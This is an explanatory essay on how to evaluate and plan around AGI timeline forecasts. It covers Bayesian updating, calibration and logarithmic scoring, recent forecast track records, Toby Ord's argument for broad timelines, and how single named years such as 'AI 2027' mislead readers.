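The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that Metaculus users expected "weakly general" AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than their estimate in early 2020. January 2026 passed, and by July the estimate was September 2027. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because a median leaves half the probability for later dates and good medians should therefore be too early about half the time.

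The arrival of AGI would also be limited evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose AGI arrives in 2031, a year to which the short forecaster gave 8.8 percent, the medium forecaster 5.0 percent and the long forecaster 0.8 percent. All three thought it would probably arrive in some other year, but none had ruled out 2031. The result favours the short forecaster over the medium one by only 1.8 to 1. It favours her over the long forecaster by 11 to 1, which is stronger evidence but far from proof. If 2030 ends without AGI, the odds shift by a factor of two in the long forecaster's favour.

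Even bold predictions about next year are weak tests of a forecaster's views. Suppose, consistent with what they wrote, that Lifland and colleagues give a SAR in 2027 a 65 percent chance and Mowshowitz gives it 45 percent. If a SAR arrives, the odds that Lifland and colleagues are right rather than Mowshowitz rise by a factor of 65/45, or about 1.4. If no SAR arrives and nobody slows AI development, the odds shift towards Mowshowitz by a factor of 55/35, or about 1.6.

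Some predictions can't be tested. Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report*, which includes predictions for the next twelve months that he later grades. Of last year's ten, he marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of this year's nine is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI. It also doesn't include a probability, so even if everyone agreed on what happened, they couldn't tell how confident Benaich had been.

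### Scoring many forecasts

To judge a forecaster, you need her probabilities for many questions. If she is well calibrated, things she calls 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time, and the same holds for her other probabilities.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 90 percent will get three or more wrong about 7 percent of the time. With a hundred such predictions, she would almost never get thirty or more wrong.

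Questions about AI are also far from independent. If twenty forecasts all assume that progress will continue at its old rate, and it speeds up, all twenty may be wrong. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at the AI milestones that 352 experts dated in 2016, and finds that only one had fallen outside their 90 percent intervals, because AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. That is a very good result, but it may reflect one good guess about the overall pace of AI rather than many separate ones.

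Good calibration also doesn't mean that a forecaster knows much. If it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide on which days to carry an umbrella.

The logarithmic score measures calibration and knowledge together. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 100 percent to the right answer scores 0, and all other scores are negative. If AGI arrives in 2031, the short forecaster scores ln 0.088 = −2.4, the medium forecaster −3.0 and the long forecaster −4.8.

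The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$. Her expected score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = p$. If she believes 70 percent and reports 70, she expects −0.61. If she exaggerates and reports 90, she expects −0.76. If she reports 100 percent and the event doesn't happen, her score is minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. A simpler rule that just paid her the probability she gave to the right answer would tempt her to report 100 percent whenever she believed more than 50.

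The logarithmic score also agrees with Bayes' rule, because the gap between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the result should shift your odds between them. The short and long forecasters' scores for 2031 differ by 2.4, and $e^{2.4}$ is about 11, the same ratio as before. Scores add up over many questions, so small advantages, like the 1.4 to 1 for a SAR in 2027, can amount to strong evidence.

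### How recent forecasts have done

AGI can arrive only once, so the many questions needed to test forecasts have to be about nearer milestones. In October 2026, Todd compared about eighteen months of progress with what he and others had predicted.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
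| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: around 2054 | September 2026 |

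Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027* also did well, as events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario.

Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His logarithmic score on that question is therefore −2.7, while someone who said 50 percent would get −0.7. That one question should shift your odds towards the other person by a factor of seven. On two of his formal forecasts, progress was faster than his intervals allowed. He blames himself for hedging between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because AI stayed on the faster one. However, his forecast of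 $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was probably too high.

These misses suggest that people who forecast AI's abilities by extending the older trend should shorten their timelines. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of AI's effects on society. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Someone whose AGI forecast depends on economic change could therefore reasonably revise it much less.

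The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026, the panelists predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

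The median expert also gave a 50 percent chance to an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Starting from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in February 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in October 2026 if it doubled every four. Unless progress on this test slowed sharply, the experts' median of 2030 was years too late, and the superforecasters' median of 2028 was also too late.

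But the time horizon is becoming a worse test as AI improves. In January, Cotra forecast a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. But METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart, so the 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough to contain Cotra's whole range for December.

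In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters who want their forecasts tested in 2027 may have to rely more on judgements by people with access to the companies. In September, for example, METR (2026) judged it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

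## How broad a distribution should be, and how to plan with it

Forecasters who study the same evidence disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should respond by holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He thinks people put too much effort into working out which camp is right and too little into deciding how to act when nobody knows.

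### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord gives two reasons. The first is that anyone with a narrow distribution has to be confident that many well-informed people are wrong. When two equally good experts disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time. Experts on AGI also come from different fields. An economist who has studied earlier waves of automation may know something important that an AI researcher isn't qualified to judge, and vice versa.

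The second reason is that forecasters' own distributions are already wide. Ord cites leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80 percent interval spanned at least 50 years. Even Kokotajlo's interval in March 2026 ran from one to about 25 years.

Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarised a July interview in which Ord gave the same median and much the same interval.

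Part of Ord's late tail comes from forecasting when companies *will* build such AI, rather than when they *could*. In the 80,000 Hours transcript *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he complains that many people estimate the "could" date instead. He sees at least a 10 percent chance that a deliberate decision, such as a global moratorium, prevents it from arriving by 2040. Anyone who agrees can't be more than 90 percent confident that it will arrive by then, however fast the technology improves. Ord adds that a deliberate slowdown makes a "could" forecast impossible to test. Wiblin still finds "could" forecasts useful for some purposes, because they set the deadline by which society has to decide whether to go ahead.

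### Mixing the three example views

A simple way to account for disagreement between forecasters is to combine their distributions in a mixture, as the surveys of AI researchers did. For example, a mixture could give a third of the weight to each of the short, medium and long forecasters from earlier, whose medians are 4, 13 and 40 years from the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | By end of 2030 | After 2100 |
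|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium view alone | End of 2039 | 4 to 47 years | 12% | 4% |
| Equal mixture of all three | Autumn 2039 | 2 to 76 years | 21% | 10% |

Switching from the medium view to the mixture hardly moves the median, which stays at about 2039, because the short and long views pull it in opposite directions. But the interval widens a lot at both ends. The mixture gives nearly twice as much probability to AGI by the end of 2030 and more than twice as much to a date after 2100.

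Each forecaster's uncertainty is multiplicative, so it makes sense to measure the spread on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, each person's curve has a variance of 1 (σ = 1), and the disagreement between their medians adds 0.88. Disagreement therefore accounts for a little under half of the total variance, close to the share the Forecasting Research Institute found among real experts.

Ord compares intervals by dividing the late end by the early end. This ratio is 13 for the medium view alone, 36 for the mixture, and about 33 for Ord's own forecast. Kokotajlo's ratio was about 25 in March and about 19 by July, when, according to Ord, the interval ran from nine months to 14 years. Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, was therefore proportionally less sure of the date than the invented medium forecaster.

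### When to defer to other forecasters

An equal mixture makes sense only if the forecasters are predicting the same event and the reader has no good reason to trust one more than another. It can also count disagreement twice. If the forecaster with long timelines has already widened her curve to account for the other's shorter timelines, mixing the two curves widens the result again.

Track records are of limited use in deciding whose AGI forecasts to trust. The superforecasters' poor results in Todd's comparison are a reason to give them less weight on questions about the next year or two. Those results matter less for questions about 2045, because people can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions and badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable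 from those of non-experts.

Deference also works badly when forecasters have been influenced by one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If $n$ forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$ (rho), their average is only as informative as that of

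$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8.

People who defer to each other can create this problem without meaning to. Suppose three forecasters study the evidence separately. The first gives AGI by 2030 a 60 percent chance and the other two each give it 20 percent, so their average is 33 percent. The first publishes her 60, but the second averages it with his own 20 and publishes 40. The third averages her own 20 with the mean of the two published figures and publishes 35. A reader who averages the three published numbers gets 45 percent, with the first forecaster's opinion carrying 62.5 percent of the weight. The reader also sees a range of 35 to 60 instead of 20 to 60, and concludes that the experts nearly agree.

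The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this danger in a reply to Ord's essay. To avoid such cascades, he usually states probabilities close to those he would hold without deferring to anyone. Deferring would make his distribution a little wider and his median later, though he doubts that the difference matters much. His practice seems sensible for anyone who publishes forecasts, because readers who want to combine independent opinions themselves can't extract them from forecasts that are already blended.

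### Does the evidence of late 2026 justify narrowing?

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and the revisions that followed in November, favour earlier dates. Suppose, using made-up ratios, that the year's evidence was four times as likely if the short forecaster is right as if the long one is, and twice as likely if the medium forecaster is right as if the long one is. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's weights would change from a third each to 57 percent for the short forecaster, 29 percent for the medium and 14 percent for the long.

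The mixture's median moves more than five years earlier, to spring 2034, and the 80 percent interval now runs from 1.5 to 45 years away. The interval is much shorter in years, but its late end is still 30 times as far away as its early end, compared with 36 times before, so the forecast is not much more precise in proportion.

A big reduction in the ratio would require evidence against late dates in particular, which is harder to get. Ord told Wiblin that he used to expect AI to reach human level after perhaps one more benchmark, and now wonders if there could be ten more. One of his examples was mathematics, where people might still be needed to choose interesting questions and invent new theories even if an AI could instantly prove or refute any statement. By this argument, AI's success with a major open problem in September was impressive but didn't test the harder parts of mathematics.

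He also suspects that a new superintelligent AI would resemble a brilliant graduate applying for entry-level jobs. It might need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience for senior work. If AI took over AI research at the end of 2027, that lag alone would spread its mastery of senior jobs from 2028 to 2047. Wiblin replied that AIs might learn faster than people do, pool what thousands of copies have learned, or train on recordings of professionals at work. Ord thought pooling would help with unusual clients but not with events that happen once a decade, such as recessions, because all the copies would have to wait for the next one.

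In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence of acceleration from the first half of the year and found it less decisive than it looked. AI had become very good at well-specified tasks but still struggled with messy ones, such as managing a real café. METR's later report is stronger evidence, but it too measured progress on well-defined tasks. The report is a good reason to move probability to earlier dates and trim the late tail. Someone who now puts a 90 percent chance on AGI within three years also needs an argument that AI will quickly become good at messy work.

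### Planning for more than one date

Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's March forecast by US presidential term shows why planning for a single date, even the most likely one, is a mistake. Suppose a foundation can spend its budget on preparing for TED-AI to arrive in the current term, the next one, the one after that, or later, and that four times as much money buys twice as much preparation.

If the foundation spends everything on the next term, it has a 35 percent chance of being fully prepared and will otherwise be unprepared, so its average preparedness is 0.35. If it divides the money equally, it will be half as well prepared as it could have been, whichever term turns out to be the right one, so its average is 0.5. An even split therefore does much better than spending everything on the most likely term, even though it ignores the probabilities.

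The foundation can do slightly better still by using the probabilities. If term $i$ has probability $p_i$ and preparing for it has importance $w_i$, the foundation wants to choose budget shares $s_i$ that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\sqrt{s_i},$$

and the best shares are proportional to $(w_i p_i)^2$. The table gives them in two cases.

| TED-AI arrives in | Probability | Best share if all terms matter equally | Best share if the current term matters twice as much |
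|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 28% | 61% |
| Next term | 35% | 44% | 24% |
| The term after that | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Later | 24% | 21% | 11% |

With equal importance, the best split averages 0.52, hardly more than an even split does. In the last column, the foundation hedges by putting most of its money into the current term, although it thinks there is a 72 percent chance that the term will end without TED-AI.

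Ord illustrates the same idea with a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think ten years or more. The mayor can't build defences against lava in a year, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the mayor stops there, the town may waste ten years in which it could have built those defences. Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient, when the uncertainty requires preparing for every credible date.

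Plans for a late arrival of AGI should also differ because the world will have changed by then. By 2035 there will have been two more US presidential elections. Western companies may have lost access to Taiwan's chip factories, and export controls may have helped China build a stronger chip industry. High unemployment could make politicians eager to slow AI. Ord gives the example of building a European competitor to the American AI companies, which would be pointless if AGI is two years away but might be the most important project if it is ten years away.

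### How much extra weight early dates deserve

Ord thinks governments should hedge more against early arrival, when society would be least prepared. Greenblatt goes further and thinks most people who work on AI risk should focus on short timelines. Fewer people are working on these problems now than will be later, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world that resembles today's. He also thinks early arrival would be more dangerous. He expects that work aimed at early dates will usually still be useful if AGI comes late, more so than work aimed at late dates would be if AGI comes early.

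Ord told Wiblin that he agrees with basically all of these points but doesn't think they apply to everyone. A project that takes years can be worth far more than a quick one. He co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It has grown to more than 10,000 people in 17 years, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

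A simple rule captures most of this dispute. Say that a slow project would be worth $M$ times as much as a quick one if AGI never interfered, and that AGI makes it worthless if it arrives before the project pays off at time $T$. Let $L$ be how much more the quick work is worth because it is timely and few others are doing it. The slow project is better when

$$M\,(1-F(T)) > L.$$

Ord gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long he thinks a book takes to be written, published and have an effect. Without a bonus for quick work ($L = 1$), he should write a book if it would be worth more than 1.25 times the quick alternative. The short forecaster gives AGI a 59 percent chance over the same period, so for her the book has to be worth about 2.4 times the alternative. If quick work has a bonus of 3, the thresholds rise to 3.75 and 7.3.

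So even someone with short timelines should sometimes start a five-year project, and the size of the bonus can matter more than whether she uses Ord's timeline or her own. People have even less evidence about $L$ than about AGI. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for all this.

Ord also warns against making decisions based on how much you might regret them. An author whose book is at the printer when transformative AI arrives will feel foolish, but may still have made the right choice. In his view, people working on AI risk need to cover all the plausible dates as a group, but each person doesn't have to prepare for every date. Someone who can achieve something useful this year should carry on with it, and someone with a good chance of a senior government post by 2035 should probably keep working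 towards it.

### Scenarios and imprecise probabilities

Sarma and colleagues at the policy institute RAND advise governments to spend less time debating exact probabilities. They recommend using forecasts to build plausible, consequential scenarios, then preparing for those. Military planners already work this way, drawing up plans for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

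Governments should therefore start with measures that help whenever AGI arrives, such as building government expertise and the capacity to test new AI systems. For policies that depend on the date, they should agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when more than half of AI research is automated. They want security policy to assume the earlier plausible dates, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects, but retraining schemes and benefit systems have to be ready beforehand because they take years to set up.

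They also set out the case against leaning too far towards early dates. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. If a small chance of catastrophe justifies any precaution, it can justify almost any amount of spending.

The plan's weak point is its reliance on triggers. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before they have decisive evidence. METR's study of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks. A government that waited for that kind of confirmation and then took two years to pass a law would be too late under many short forecasts.

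Some philosophers and decision theorists argue that when evidence is this thin, a rational person should hold a set of probability distributions, containing every one the evidence allows, rather than a single distribution. On this view, the forecaster who would buy a ticket on AGI at $45 but sell only at $65 has described her opinion accurately, and an average such as the equal mixture is falsely precise. Planners use the term deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities or on how to calculate them.

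A five-year project with $M = 3$ is better than a quick alternative with $L = 1.5$ if the chance of AGI within five years is below 50 percent. The short, medium and long forecasters put that chance at 59, 17 and 2 percent. Someone who accepts all three distributions and refuses to weight them can't say which project is better. If she picks the option with the better worst case, she chooses the quick project, as she would if she believed only the short forecaster. If she weights the three distributions equally, the chance is 26 percent and she chooses the five-year project.

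The usual reply is that choices imply probabilities anyway. Someone who picks the quick project for its expected value is acting as if the chance were at least 50 percent, and it is better to say so openly so others can challenge it. The same applies to RAND's method, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how much to spend on each.

This reply exposes inconsistent plans, but it doesn't prove that people have precise beliefs. One decision reveals only which side of a threshold someone is acting on, and she may have been nearly indifferent. Suppose a ministry rejects a five-year research programme because AGI will probably come first, then rejects an emergency plan that would be worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent. Rejecting the programme makes sense only if the chance of AGI within five years is at least 50 percent, while rejecting the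 emergency plan makes sense only if that chance is at most 10 percent. With a wide enough set of probabilities, officials could defend each refusal separately and end up doing nothing. Applying one rough distribution to both decisions would prevent that, even if nobody believes its probabilities are accurate to the second digit.

### How named years mislead

People who communicate a timeline usually have to shorten it, often to a single year. Ord says that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

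*AI 2027* is the best-known case. Kokotajlo said on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that he and his colleagues chose what they thought was the most likely continuation at each point in the story. The whole story can still be unlikely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. The scenario went viral, and Ord notes that many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. He expects some people to dismiss its authors, and the wider community concerned about AI risk, if 2027 passes without incident.

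Later headlines have added to the confusion. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. The AI Futures Project's figures for AGI were 2028 and December 2030, and by October he had since moved his forecasts earlier twice. Less than six weeks after that report, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". "As soon as" introduces an early possibility, which most of the distributions above would allow, while "pushes back to" suggests a best guess. A reader who saw only the two headlines might miss this difference and think that expert opinion had jumped by seven years.

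If 2027 ends without TED-AI, whether that counts against Kokotajlo will depend on which of his forecasts people are judging. In March 2026, he gave a 73 percent chance that TED-AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, so its absence in 2027 would match what he expected then. By November he was predicting superintelligence in 2027, and a year without TED-AI would count against that forecast.
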